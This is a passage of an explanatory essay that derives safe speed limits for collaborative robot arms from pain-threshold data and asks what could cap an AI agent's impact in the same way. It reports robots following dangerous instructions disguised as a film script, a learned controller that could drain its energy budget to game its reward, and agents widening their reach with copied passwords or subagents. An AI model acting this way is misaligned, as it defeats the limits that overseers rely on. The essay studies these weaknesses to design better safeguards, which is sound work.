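# Physical kinetic-energy limits as a model for capping AI agent impact

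## How energy limits protect people from robots

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by choosing and carrying out actions, usually through software tools such as a web browser, a command line or a payment system. The agent's policy is the rule, usually learned, that determines which action it takes in each situation. A reward is a number that scores the agent's behavior, and developers use it in training to shape the policy. A side effect is a change the agent causes that its task did not call for. For example, an agent might free up disk space, as asked, by deleting the only copy of someone's photographs.

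Developers can try to prevent side effects by giving the agent a better policy. They can also limit what the agent could do under any policy, without changing the one it has. Such limits might apply to the agent's reach (the systems, data, accounts and people it can affect), its speed (how many actions it can take in a given time) and its resources (the money, computing power, credentials and attempts it may use). They might also apply to reversibility, meaning whether someone can undo an action's effects and how much work or money that would take.

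Engineers cannot guarantee that a robot arm will never hit a person working beside it, so they restrict its mass and speed until a collision cannot deliver more energy than a body tolerates. Limits on reach, speed, resources and reversibility might similarly restrict the harm an AI agent can do. The robot case needs explaining first, in some detail, because its limits depend on measurements of human bodies and some simple physics that relates those measurements to the machine.

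### Measuring what a body tolerates

Industrial robots used to work behind fences. In 2016 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction Through Variable Impedance Control Based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) lists its four modes of operation: the robot stands still while a person is in its space, a person leads the arm by hand, the robot adjusts its speed to its distance from the person, or the robot works under power and force limiting. Power and force limiting is for robots that may bump into someone while moving on their own. It allows contact with people but caps the force, pressure and energy of that contact.

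The cap is set at the onset of pain, well below serious injury, partly for practical reasons. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, point out that very little accurate data on mild injury exists, because researchers have had to work from cadavers, crash-test dummies and reconstructed accidents. Living volunteers can report pain. Using pain as the limit assumes that it starts before damage does. Park, Han and colleagues (2019) state this assumption explicitly in *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots*.

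The main measurements come from *Kollaborierende Roboter* (Muttray, Melia and colleagues, 2014), a University of Mainz study that mapped pain thresholds across the body. It tested 29 body sites in three rounds on 100 healthy adults aged 18 to 66, of whom 57 were men and 40 worked in the metal industry. A machine pressed a small metal plunger against the skin with steadily rising force, and a film on the plunger recorded how the pressure spread. According to DGUV's *Human mechanical strain limits (pain thresholds)* (2015), a summary from the German accident insurers behind the project, participants pressed a button to signal their pain threshold, which the Mainz team defined as the lowest force or pressure that a person feels as pain.

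The median threshold was 15 newtons (N) at the chewing muscle and 58 N at the pad of the index finger. One newton is roughly the weight of a small apple. The middle 80 percent of participants ranged from 9 to 26 N at the chewing muscle and from 35 to 102 N at the fingertip. Most of this variation came from differences between people. Men and metalworkers had higher thresholds, while age made little difference.

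The same study offers some support for the assumption that pain precedes injury. In 12,047 measurements, the team counted 16 slight bruises on ten people and only occasional irritated or grazed skin. Muttray and colleagues concluded that the pain threshold is a safe limit for clamping and squeezing forces in healthy people, but cautioned that the result does not readily apply to people who are ill.

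The limits in ISO/TS 15066 come from two sources, according to Behrens, Pliske and colleagues (2022) in *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*. The pressure limits, which apply when a fairly small, semi-sharp part of the robot pins the body, come from the Mainz data. The limits for blunt contact are based on estimates from older literature and are considered preliminary. DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements* likewise reports that the first reference limits came from a search of publications and injury databases, before the Mainz project.

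The force limit for the face is 65 N, more than four times the median threshold at the chewing muscle. The two figures are consistent because a broad surface spreads a load that a plunger 14 millimeters wide concentrates. But the 65 N limit, which the example below uses, rests on weaker evidence than the threshold does.

Researchers have been working to replace those estimates with measurements. Behrens and colleagues tested 112 people at 28 body sites, using a press for pinching and a swinging pendulum for impacts. In *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, Han and colleagues (2022) tested 40 men and found that pain began on average between about 24 and 107 N, depending on the site, and reached the most the men would bear at 90 to 430 N. In *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, Han and colleagues (2024) describe a later impact trial with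 37 people. The resulting limits differed considerably from those of earlier studies, which they attribute to differences in contact conditions. The limits are best treated as conventions that are based on real measurements and open to revision.

The Mainz plunger pressed slowly, but a collision begins with a brief blow, and tissue withstands a brief load better than a sustained one. ISO/TS 15066 therefore doubles the limits for contacts shorter than half a second, except on the skull, forehead and face.

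In February 2025 ISO moved most of the specification into a new edition of ISO 10218-2, its standard for installed robot applications. The contents list of BSI's *BS EN ISO 10218-2* (2025), the identical British edition, puts the contact limits in Annex M and the methods for validating an application in Annex N. Both annexes are "informative", which in a standard means they are guidance, not requirements. The standard covers workplaces with adult workers. ISO (2025) excludes consumer products, medical uses and any setting where the public or non-working adults have access.

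The revision also dropped the term "collaborative robot". ISO (2025) explains in the companion standard, ISO 10218-1, that only an application can be collaborative, and an application includes the tool, the workpiece and the task program as well as the arm. A light, slow arm is more dangerous with a blade on the end than with a foam pad.

### From a pain threshold to a speed limit

Pain thresholds are measured in newtons, but a robot's programmer sets its speed, so the thresholds have to be converted into speed limits. Zanella and colleagues work through the conversion step by step, using only momentum, energy and a spring.

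In a simple model of the collision, the robot is a single mass $m_R$ moving at speed $v_0$, the body part is a second mass $m_H$ at rest, and the flesh is a spring of stiffness $k$ between them. Both are effective masses, meaning the mass that the robot or body part presents at the point of contact, rather than the mass a scale would show. A forearm weighs about 1.4 kg, but ISO/TS 15066 assigns it 2 kg because part of the upper arm and shoulder moves with it. It assigns a thigh the full body weight of 75 kg because a standing person's leg cannot swing out of the way. The specification calculates the robot's effective mass as the load plus half the mass of all its moving parts.

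On contact the spring starts to compress. The robot slows down and the body part speeds up, until for an instant both move at the same speed $v_*$. Momentum is the same before and after, so

$$m_R v_0 = (m_R + m_H)\,v_* \quad\Rightarrow\quad v_* = \frac{m_R}{m_R+m_H}\,v_0 .$$

At that instant the flesh is at its most compressed and the force on it peaks. Now compare the kinetic energy of the two masses before contact with what they have left at the peak:

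$$\tfrac12 m_R v_0^2 - \tfrac12 (m_R+m_H)\,v_*^2 = \tfrac12\, m\, v_0^2, \qquad m = \frac{m_R m_H}{m_R+m_H}.$$

The quantity $m$ is the reduced mass of the pair. It is always smaller than the lighter of the two. The energy that has gone missing from the motion now sits in the spring. A spring compressed by a distance $x$ pushes back with force $F = kx$ and stores energy $\tfrac12 kx^2$, which equals $F^2/2k$. If $F_{\max}$ is the largest force the body part should feel, the flesh may store at most $F_{\max}^2/2k$. Setting the two energies equal gives the speed limit:

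$$\tfrac12\, m\, v_{\max}^2 = \frac{F_{\max}^2}{2k} \quad\Rightarrow\quad v_{\max} = \frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{k\,m}} .$$

The energy budget $F_{\max}^2/2k$ depends only on the body part, so the same budget applies to any machine that might strike that part. The machine's design matters only when an engineer converts the budget into a speed limit. A lighter arm can move faster within the same budget. Halving the reduced mass raises the speed limit by about 40 percent, because mass enters under a square root, whereas doubling the permitted force doubles the limit.

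The derivation also does not depend on what happens after the peak. ISO/TS 15066 reaches the same formula by assuming that the two bodies stay together and that the flesh absorbs all the lost energy. Zanella and colleagues show that this assumption is unnecessary, because the greatest load of the impact has already passed by the time the arm bounces off or keeps pushing.

The spring is a rougher approximation, because real tissue stiffens as it compresses and also damps the motion. Behrens and colleagues call such a model a considerable simplification, but they used one to plan their pendulum tests because earlier work had found that it estimates peak force well.

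### The formula applied to one arm

Zanella and colleagues base their calculations on the Franka Emika Panda, a light seven-jointed arm common in research laboratories. Under the ISO rule, the arm has an effective mass of 5.545 kg with no tool or load attached. The figures for the human body come from a table in ISO/TS 15066, which Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi reproduce.

For the face, the force limit is 65 N, the stiffness is 75 N per millimeter (75,000 N per meter) and the effective mass is 4.4 kg.

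$$m = \frac{5.545 \times 4.4}{5.545 + 4.4} = 2.45\ \text{kg}$$

$$v_{\max} = \frac{65}{\sqrt{75{,}000 \times 2.45}} = \frac{65}{429} = 0.15\ \text{m/s}$$

$$\frac{F_{\max}^2}{2k} = \frac{65^2}{2 \times 75{,}000} = 0.028\ \text{J}$$

So the robot arm may approach a face at 15 centimeters per second, and the flesh may absorb about 0.03 joules. A 100-gram apple gains about that much energy by falling three centimeters.

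The force limit for the chest doubles from 140 to 280 N if the impact is brief. The chest has a stiffness of 25 N per millimeter, which makes it softer than the face, and an effective mass of 40 kg.

$$m = \frac{5.545 \times 40}{5.545 + 40} = 4.87\ \text{kg}$$

$$v_{\max} = \frac{280}{\sqrt{25{,}000 \times 4.87}} = \frac{280}{349} = 0.80\ \text{m/s}$$

$$\frac{F_{\max}^2}{2k} = \frac{280^2}{2 \times 25{,}000} = 1.57\ \text{J}$$

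The chest tolerates a little over five times the speed and more than fifty times the energy. The apple would have to fall from 1.6 meters to match that. Repeating the steps for a hand, whose limit is also doubled, to 280 N, completes the table.

| Body part | Force limit | Stiffness | Effective mass | Speed limit | Energy the flesh may store | Energy the arm may carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
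| Face | 65 N | 75 N/mm | 4.4 kg | 0.15 m/s | 0.028 J | 0.064 J |
| Chest, brief impact | 280 N | 25 N/mm | 40 kg | 0.80 m/s | 1.57 J | 1.79 J |
| Hand, brief impact | 280 N | 75 N/mm | 0.6 kg | 1.39 m/s | 0.52 J | 5.35 J |

The last column gives the arm's own kinetic energy at the speed limit. The hand's flesh is allowed to absorb only a third as much energy as the chest's, yet the arm is allowed to move faster toward the hand and carry ten times more energy than its flesh could safely absorb. This is because the hand is light, so the arm knocks it aside and keeps most of its own energy. The reasoning holds only while the hand is free to move, and a collision is much more dangerous if the hand is trapped against a table.

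A robot usually cannot detect what it is about to hit. Zanella and colleagues note that without reliable sensing of where people are, the operator has to assume the robot could hit the most sensitive target, the face, so the face limit of 0.15 m/s applies throughout the workspace. For most parts of the body, the arm could safely move at least ten times as fast if it could detect what it was about to hit.

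A robot arm's effective mass at the point of contact depends on its posture and on the direction of the blow, but the ISO rule uses a constant instead. For the Franka, this cuts the average permitted speed toward the chest to 57 percent of what the fuller calculation allows. In some postures, though, the true effective mass is higher than the constant, and the rule permits too much speed. The rule's inputs can also be hard to find. Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022), in *ISO/TS 15066*, tried to apply the rule to four commercial arms and got reliable figures for the moving masses from the manufacturer of only one.

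They also found that the specification defines brief ("transient") contact inconsistently. One definition requires only that the body part can recoil, while another also requires the contact to be short. The definitions do not settle how to classify contact in which an arm traps a hand for an instant and then backs off, so assessors can defend either the ordinary limit or the doubled limit for transient contact. Under the formula, the doubled limit allows twice the speed.

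### Limits in the machine and limits in the controller

An engineer can enforce a calculated speed limit by building a robot that is physically unable to exceed it, or by using a controller to restrict a robot that could. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1 distinguishes these cases by sorting robots into two classes.

*New standards for industrial robots* (Ferraro, Freda and Pera, 2025) classifies a robot as Class I if its moving parts have a mass of 10 kg or less, its arm's top speed is 250 millimeters per second or less, and the arm can exert no more than 50 N of force. Any other robot is Class II. The classification depends on the hardware's maximum capability and ignores safety functions, so a strong, fast arm whose software limits it to 200 millimeters per second is still Class II. The Franka arm in the example is also Class II, because its effective mass of 5.545 kg with no load implies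 about 11 kg of moving parts, which exceeds the 10 kg limit.

A robot's class determines how reliable its safety functions must be. Machine control standards grade this reliability by performance level, from a (lowest) to e. A Class II robot needs level d or an equivalent. One way to meet this is to show that dangerous failures occur at a rate below 4.43 in ten million per hour, or about one in 250 years of continuous running. A Class I robot needs only level b, which a single control channel with no monitoring can reach. The lower requirement is sensible because, when the motors cannot move the arm fast enough to do much harm, less depends on the software that slows them down.

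Ferraro and colleagues write that 50 N is below the onset of pain for every body area in the Mainz study. It is below every entry in ISO's table of force limits, the lowest of which is 65 N for the face, but it is not below all the pain thresholds measured in the study. Half the participants felt pain at the chewing muscle at 15 N or less, though the force was applied through a small plunger.

Ferraro and colleagues take the 50 N to describe a sustained squeeze, but a moving arm's momentum can make it briefly exceed its own squeezing force when it hits something. An unloaded arm with the full 10 kg of moving parts has an effective mass of 5 kg under the ISO rule. At 250 millimeters per second, the spring formula gives a peak of about 105 N on a face, well over the limit. A Class I label therefore narrows the range of possible harm but does not establish that the robot is safe. The firm that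 installs it must still carry out a risk assessment, as it would for Class II.

The opposite approach accepts a capable arm and puts the limit in software. A good example is the control barrier function, a mathematical tool for keeping a machine inside a chosen set of safe states. Califano, Logmans and Roozing (2024), in *Limiting Kinetic Energy Through Control Barrier Functions*, used one to cap the kinetic energy of a Franka arm. They define a safety margin

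$$h = K_{\max} - K,$$

where $K$ is the arm's kinetic energy at the moment and $K_{\max}$ is the cap. The arm is in a safe state as long as $h$ is not negative. A filter sits between the ordinary controller and the motors and enforces the condition

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\gamma h,$$

with $\gamma$ a positive constant that the engineer picks. The condition lets the margin shrink only in proportion to what remains of it. Far below the cap the arm can speed up freely. Close to the cap it can gain energy only slowly, and at the cap it cannot gain any. The ordinary controller requests a set of motor torques up to a thousand times a second. If the request meets the condition, the filter passes it on unchanged. If not, the filter finds the nearest set of torques that does.

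Califano and colleagues prove that the filter never adds net energy to the arm, whatever the ordinary controller commands, so it acts as a brake. (Other designs use "energy tanks", software energy budgets that a controller draws down as it moves the arm.) Because the filter doesn't require a model of the controller, it can be added to a learned controller whose inner workings nobody understands. It does require data about the arm, including its inertia and the speed of every joint.

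In one experiment, the target position jumped by 40 centimeters, so the controller threw the arm sideways. The arm's kinetic energy reached 2.3 J without the filter and stayed under the cap when the filter was set to 1 J. By the formula given earlier, 1 J is acceptable for an arm that might hit a chest but about fifteen times too much for one that might hit a face. The method takes the cap, $K_{\max}$, as an input from whatever system judges how close people are.

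In another test, the researchers tied the arm down with a string under 50 N of tension and then released it, much as if the arm had slipped off a surface it was pressing on. With $\gamma$ set to 50, the arm's energy briefly exceeded the cap. They attribute this to motors that could not follow the requested torques closely enough. Smaller values of $\gamma$ kept the energy well below the cap but made the arm move more cautiously.

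The larger gap is that the filter may not limit energy added from outside the robot. In one test, with the ordinary controller switched off and the cap at 0.3 J, a team member pushed the arm by hand. The filter's model did not include the push, so the arm's energy rose past the cap. Giving the filter an estimate of the outside force brought the energy close to the limit, but it still overshot because the estimate was poor.

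Califano and colleagues also derive how far the arm's energy exceeds its cap once the arm settles under a steady push. The excess equals the power of the push divided by $\gamma$, and a final experiment confirmed this relation. With $\gamma$ at 50, a push of 5 watts would keep the arm's energy 0.1 J above its cap. That excess alone is more than the 0.064 J the arm may carry toward a face.

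## Where energy limits fall short for robots

The overshoots in those tests came from imperfect enforcement. But an arm kept exactly at its energy cap can still hurt someone, because the cap is based on assumptions about the collision that are not always true, such as that the person can recoil.

### When the body part cannot move

An arm knocks a free hand aside, which is why the Franka arm may approach one at 1.39 m/s. A hand trapped against a table has nowhere to go, so its flesh has to absorb all of the arm's energy. Zanella and colleagues model this by making the effective mass of the body part infinite. The reduced mass then equals the robot's own effective mass:

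$$v_{\max} = \frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{k\,m_R}} .$$

A trapped hand may also stay trapped, so the ordinary force limit of 140 N applies instead of the doubled one:

$$v_{\max} = \frac{140}{\sqrt{75{,}000 \times 5.545}} = \frac{140}{645} = 0.22\ \text{m/s}$$

At that speed the arm carries 0.13 J, compared with the 5.35 J it may carry toward a free hand.

For sustained contact, ISO/TS 15066 removes the doubling but leaves the hand's effective mass at 0.6 kg, as if the hand could still recoil. This gives a speed limit of 0.69 m/s. A robot arm moving that fast would press on the trapped hand with about 450 N according to the clamped formula, more than three times the force limit. For the chest, the two calculations differ by only about 7 percent because a 40 kg torso hardly moves during the impact. Zanella and colleagues conclude that the ISO approach may underestimate the risk of clamping, with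 the largest discrepancies at the neck, hands and arms.

Kirschner and colleagues checked the hand calculation on four commercial arms, using a force gauge in place of the trapped hand. Treating the hand as free would allow speeds of about 1.25 to 1.3 m/s, but the team did not test these because they expected forces above the 500 N the gauge could take. Treating the hand as clamped, but with the doubled limit of 280 N, gave speeds of 0.28 to 0.40 m/s. At those speeds, the measured peaks ranged from 228 to 427 N, depending on the arm and where in its workspace the contact happened. The 427 N peak came from an arm whose mass the team had overstated for lack of data, which should have made the predicted force too high. The clamped formula is safer than the ISO one but not reliable for hands, and the team recommends measuring the forces instead.

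### Contact area, power and the application

The energy budget $F_{\max}^2/2k$ depends on the shape of whatever hits the body as well as on the body part. Zanella and colleagues compare a needle and a foam ball that deliver the same energy. The needle presses with more than 1,000 N per square centimeter and causes sharp pain, while the ball stays below 50 and causes dull pain or none.

This is why ISO/TS 15066 limits pressure as well as force. If the skin tolerates a pressure $p_{\max}$ and the contact has area $A$, the permitted force is $p_{\max}A$, and the budget becomes

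$$\frac{F_{\max}^2}{2k} = \frac{p_{\max}^2 A^2}{2k} .$$

With the same stiffness, halving the contact area halves the speed limit and cuts the energy limit to a quarter. Manufacturers round off the edges of collaborative arms for this reason, but a screwdriver in the gripper makes the contact area small again.

A cap on total energy also does not limit how quickly the arm releases it. One joule delivered over a second is a gentle one-watt push, but delivered in a hundredth of a second it is a 100-watt jolt. Some research suggests that the severity of head injuries depends on this rate. Engineers can limit power too, for instance by adding damping, but Zanella and colleagues found that combining the two limits is difficult. One recent design enforces a chosen power cap and keeps the energy bounded, but does not let the engineer choose the energy bound, which makes it hard to show that the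 robot complies with ISO/TS 15066.

A limit set for one application does not carry over when the same arm gets a new job. Kirschner and colleagues estimate that measuring the forces for three contact points and two body parts takes more than five hours, and a firm has to repeat the work whenever it changes the setup. They consider this uneconomical for workplaces that change often. People's movements also matter, because the formula uses the relative speed of robot and person. Someone who runs into a stationary arm can therefore exceed the limit.

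### The cost of not knowing the target

Zanella and colleagues calculated how much speed a robot loses by applying the face limit everywhere, as it must when it cannot detect what it might hit. They computed the Franka arm's effective mass in 20 directions at each point on a five-centimeter grid, then averaged the safe speed toward each body region. They compared those averages with the fixed face limit of 0.15 m/s, or 0.10 m/s if the arm might trap someone.

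| Body region | Average safe speed, target known and free to recoil | Share left under the face limit | Share left if clamping is possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdomen | 1.74 m/s | 9% | 6% |
| Chest | 1.55 m/s | 10% | 6% |
| Lower legs | 0.83 m/s | 18% | 12% |
| Face | 0.22 m/s | 70% | 46% |

For nine of the twelve body regions, the face limit lets a robot move at 10 percent or less of the safe speed. A half-meter movement past someone's chest takes a third of a second at the chest's own limit, over three seconds at the face limit, and five seconds if clamping is possible.

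Some of the loss arises because the fixed limits use ISO's constant for the arm's effective mass, which is why the loss is 30 percent even for the face. For most regions, though, missing information about the target causes far more of the loss than the crude mass estimate does. According to Zanella and colleagues, most industrial sites accept the loss, partly because systems that track people are not yet reliable enough and partly because smaller firms prefer something simple and cheap.

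### Virtual energy tanks

A virtual energy tank, the software budget mentioned earlier, starts at a chosen number of joules, and the software subtracts the work the motors do. Zanella, Palli and colleagues (2023), in *Learning passive policies with virtual energy tanks in robotics*, use the update

$$e_{k+1} = e_k - \max\bigl(0,\; w_k^{\top}(q_{k+1}-q_k)\bigr),$$

where $e_k$ is the level of the tank at step $k$, $w_k$ is the set of motor torques and $q_k$ the set of joint angles. Torque multiplied by the angle turned is work. The maximum prevents braking from refilling the tank. When the tank runs out, the software sets the controller's torques to zero.

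*Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (Benzi, Ferraguti and Secchi, 2023) shows that a tank can enforce the ISO energy limit directly. In this design, energy that leaves the tank goes into the arm's motion, so the sum of the tank's energy and the arm's kinetic energy stays constant as long as nothing touches the arm. An arm that starts at rest with 0.5 J in the tank can therefore never carry more than 0.5 J of kinetic energy. Unlike the control barrier function described earlier, this method requires no data on the arm's inertia. The energy budget can also change depending on which human body part is nearest. Benzi and colleagues tested the design only in simulation, with an added damper to absorb energy from outside pushes.

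Limiting the tank to the energy that flesh is allowed to store treats every body part as unable to recoil. Near a free hand, the arm would get 0.52 J instead of 5.35 J and slow down needlessly. If the hand might be trapped, even 0.52 J is too much, because that figure uses the doubled force limit. The ordinary limit allows only 0.13 J.

Engineers first introduced tanks to prove passivity, meaning that a robot cannot generate unlimited energy of its own. A passive robot stays stable in contact with any passive object, even one its designers know nothing about. But the proof works for any finite budget, so a 1,000 J tank satisfies it as well as a 1 J tank. Until those 1,000 J are gone, the controller can do whatever it would have done without a tank. In their 2026 review, Zanella and colleagues describe such a tank as little more than a trick for proving passivity, and they call it a misconception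 that passivity amounts to safety.

An energy tank that is too small stops the robot before it finishes its task. Zanella, Palli and colleagues suggest running the controller many times without a tank, recording the most energy it uses, and setting the budget slightly higher. They did this with 100 runs of a simulated arm opening a door. When they added a disturbing force, the controller's energy use kept climbing without the tank, but the tank stopped it at the budget. An empty tank can therefore also signal that something unusual has happened. However, this budget is based on the energy needed to open a door, which may be enough to injure a person's face.

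The same team trained a learning controller with a limited energy tank to swing a simulated pendulum upright and balance it. Each attempt ended if the tank was empty. The controller learned more slowly than one trained without a tank, but it reached the same final score and used less energy once trained. During training, the controller without a tank used up to almost 50 times as much energy. The team had to avoid negative rewards, because a controller that loses points at every step could improve its score by draining the tank to end the attempt early.

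Zhang, Solak and colleagues (2025), in *Passivity-Centric Safe Reinforcement Learning for Contact-Rich Robotic Tasks*, trained controllers to guide a Franka arm through a maze by touch, with limits on both the energy budget and the rate of energy flow. In simulation, the controller trained without energy limits always finished the maze. The success rate was 99 percent with an 8 J budget and 91 percent with a 4 J budget. Adding a flow limit of 0.7 watts to the 8 J budget lowered the success rate to 62 percent on average, with large differences between training runs.

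Training under the limits made the controllers use less energy, but they could still break the limits unless a separate filter checked their commands. Zhang and colleagues left that filter off during training so that the controllers would experience the consequences of bad commands and learn to avoid them. On the real arm, all nine runs of the energy-trained controllers succeeded, while the other controller failed one run in three by pressing too hard at a turn. These are too few runs to say much about reliability, but the results fit the simulations.

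### Harm without a collision

All of these methods limit the energy of the arm's motion, but many of the dangers in a home come from other sources. A quarter of a liter of boiling water gives off about 66,000 J as it cools to body temperature, roughly a million times the 0.064 J that the arm may carry toward a face. A robot can pour that water slowly enough to satisfy every limit described so far. A power tool also gets energy from its own motor, which limits on the arm's motion don't cover.

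In *AI robots can go rogue*, Barez (2026) points out that a robot pouring water makes the same movement whether the water lands in a mug or on a child's hand. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are starting a research group on robot safety, give the example of a robot handing a knife to a toddler. They argue that existing standards cover only immediate harm on impact.

Energy limits do not ensure what roboticists call semantic safety, which depends on what objects are and what people will do with them. In *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) contrast it with physical safety, which can be defined mathematically as keeping the robot out of a set of unsafe physical states. They consider it infeasible to list every semantic constraint. For example, a robot can safely hand an uncut blueberry to an adult but not to a one-year-old, who may choke on it well after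 the robot has let go.

This mattered little for a long time because factory robots repeated fixed tasks that an engineer had assessed in advance. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) notes that robot safety research was mostly about avoiding collisions until developers began to control robots with large AI models trained on text and images. A robot controlled by such a model can take on tasks that no one has assessed.

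In *HazardArena*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that turn camera images and instructions into arm movements distinguish safe from unsafe versions of the same movement. They trained one only on harmless tasks and ran it on a real Franka arm. The arm handed objects to a soft mannequin representing a baby, with safe stand-ins for the dangerous objects. It completed the harmless hand-over in 89 of 100 trials and the unsafe one in 82. Because the two movements are similar, a limit on speed or energy would have allowed both. Adding examples of refusal to the training reduced the unsafe hand-overs to zero, while the arm still completed 83 harmless ones. In simulation, however, the retrained models made mistakes when the safe and unsafe versions looked nearly alike.

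*Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) found that general-purpose chat models' refusals in chat did not carry over to robot control. It tested seven current models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on five unsafe robot tasks, such as pouring ammonia and bleach into one cup. *SayDo* (2026), which tested six models on eleven simulated tasks, also measures a failure that text-based safety tests miss. According to *LEASH* (2026), real-robot tests of GPT-6 Astra have produced unsafe actions and damaged hardware.

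Telling a model to be careful can also make it less helpful, because the same force can set a dislocated wrist or break a healthy one. In *On the Dual-Use Dilemma in Physical Reasoning and Force*, Xie, Rice and Correll (2025) asked three older models to plan how hard a robot should grip a person's wrist or neck. Adding an instruction never to injure a human reduced harmful plans from 67 percent of responses to under 2 percent, but it also reduced helpful ones from 91 to 45 percent.

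Energy limits can't make these judgments, but they don't depend on them either. Barez and colleagues found that robots which refused a plain order to hit someone would accept dangerous instructions presented as dialogue for a film script. Barez therefore wants protections that work even when the AI is wrong, such as zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter and a physical emergency brake. Sinha and colleagues likewise value soft materials and mechanically safe designs because they expect some control failures whatever the software. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes combining the two approaches, with the model reasoning about whether an action is safe while lower-level systems avoid collisions. If the model cannot change the limit, an arm limited to 0.15 m/s cannot strike a face hard enough to break a bone, even if someone has tricked the model into trying.

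## What could stand in for mass and speed in an AI agent

An AI agent that works through software has no moving mass, so a limit like the robot arm's would have to apply to something else. The obvious candidates are reach, speed, resources and reversibility. Judging them requires understanding more clearly why limiting kinetic energy works so well for robots.

### Why the robot limit works

Engineers can calculate a robot arm's kinetic energy at any moment from its effective mass and speed. That energy limits the harm a blow can do, because flesh cannot absorb more energy from the blow than the arm brings to it. All of the arm's energy comes from its motors, from gravity or from someone pushing it, so engineers can track it with a virtual energy tank.

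The limit holds whatever commands the controller gives, even for the learning controllers that Zanella and colleagues discuss, because something outside the controller enforces it, such as a weak motor or a filter on its commands.

Finally, the threshold comes from a growing body of data on what hurts people. *Towards Unconstrained Collision Injury Protection Data Sets* (2024) describes tests in which researchers struck pigs' feet, as stand-ins for human hands, and recorded how often the blow cut the skin or damaged tendon or bone. An engineer can combine this data with a robot's effective mass to choose a speed. If marks on the skin are acceptable, a robot that could tell in advance whether it would hit a finger or a hand could move up to eight times as fast.

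The table below tests the four candidates against these six conditions.

| Condition | Reach | Speed | Resources | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable | Partly. An operator can list permissions, but not everyone who might act on the agent's output | Yes, as actions per second, though one action may delete one file or a million | Yes for money, computing time and attempts. Counting credentials does not show what they open | Partly. An operator can rehearse a restore, but only on systems that keep old versions |
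| Bounds harm through a known channel | Yes for direct changes, no for effects that people or other programs pass on | Weakly. People get time to step in, but a single action may do all the harm | Money bounds what the agent can lose by spending. Computing power has no fixed relation to harm | Yes for damage that a restore repairs, no for leaked secrets |
| Cannot be had for free | No. A password found in a file extends reach at no cost | No. A script or a second agent multiplies actions | Yes for money, no for credentials, which anyone can copy | No. Destroying something usually costs less than restoring it |
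| Holds whatever the agent intends | Yes, unless the barrier has a flaw the agent can exploit | Yes, on every channel the cap covers | Yes, if the agent has no other source | Only if the agent cannot delete the backups |
| Enforced outside the agent | Yes, by the operating system or network | Yes, by the server that receives the requests | Yes, by a bank or cloud provider | Yes for stored data, no for what people have already read |
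| Threshold from injury data | No | No | Partly. An owner can state a bearable loss | Partly. An operator can time a restore and cost it |

All four candidates can be enforced fairly well. An operating system can block a request without information about why the agent made it, much as the filter on the Franka arm limits torques without a model of the controller.

These stand-ins do worse on the condition that the agent cannot create more of the quantity. Energy is conserved, so an arm that uses a joule has one joule less. Information is not conserved, so an agent that copies a password still has the original. The agent can also start a subagent (a second agent that it builds, starts or instructs) that acts alongside it. Money comes closest to energy because a payment leaves the payer with less. A prepaid card with a fixed balance therefore works much like an energy tank, but most of what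 an agent can damage isn't money.

The lack of injury data is just as serious. A pain threshold is useful because human bodies are fairly alike. At the chewing muscle, thresholds for the middle 80 percent of the Mainz volunteers differed by a factor of about three. Organizations differ far more in what they can tolerate. Losing access to records for an hour might inconvenience a furniture shop but kill a hospital patient, so no single number could work for all organizations as the 65 N limit does for the face.

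### Information as a limit on control

An agent has to know something about a system to steer it precisely, so information is a natural candidate for a more general limit. A theorem from control theory connects information about a system to control over it.

The theorem uses entropy, which measures uncertainty about a system's state in bits:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x),$$

where $p(x)$ is the probability of state $x$. A switch that is equally likely to be on or off has one bit of entropy. A controller that reliably turns the switch off removes that bit. In 2000, Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved that

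$$\Delta H_{\text{closed}} \le \Delta H_{\text{open}} + I(X;C).$$

Here $\Delta H_{\text{closed}}$ is the entropy that a controller can remove if it observes the system before acting, and $\Delta H_{\text{open}}$ is the most it could remove without observing it. $I(X;C)$ is the number of bits the controller learns about the system's state from the observation. Each bit therefore lets the controller remove at most one extra bit of entropy.

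Touchette and Lloyd's example is a system with two states, such as a switch that is on or off, and a controller that can only flip it or leave it alone. Flipping the switch blindly is useless, because it is still equally likely to be on or off. If the controller looks first, it gains one bit of information and can flip the switch only when it is on. This removes exactly one bit of uncertainty, the most the theorem allows.

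The theorem matters most for unstable systems. If uncertainty about a system's state doubles at every step, a controller must gather at least one bit per step to hold the system in place. Restricting what an agent can observe would therefore limit how precisely it can steer such a system.

It would not restrict how much damage the agent can do. Suppose the controller also has a button that forces the switch off from either state. The controller can now remove the bit without looking, because $\Delta H_{\text{open}}$ has risen from zero to one. Software agents have many commands that work like this button. For example, overwriting a one-terabyte disk with zeros can remove up to eight trillion bits of entropy, without the agent reading any of them first. Other kinds of damage, such as scrambling a database, add entropy, and the theorem does not limit increases in entropy. An agent can often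 break a system without controlling it, and Touchette and Lloyd say that control itself takes more than limiting a system's entropy.

The bound is also weak for agents that act many times. *Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (2019) points out that the inequality covers a single step. The multi-step version guarantees only that some strategy stays within the bound, and other strategies may exceed it because they also use earlier observations.

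### Empowerment

Instead of limiting what flows into an agent, one could measure how much influence can flow out. Empowerment is the best-known measure of this kind. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, define it as the capacity of the channel from an agent's actuators to its later sensor readings. Channel capacity is a term from communications engineering for the largest number of bits that a sender can reliably get through to a receiver. In this case the agent's actions are the message, and the later state of the world is what arrives:

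$$\text{Empowerment}(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A;S'),$$

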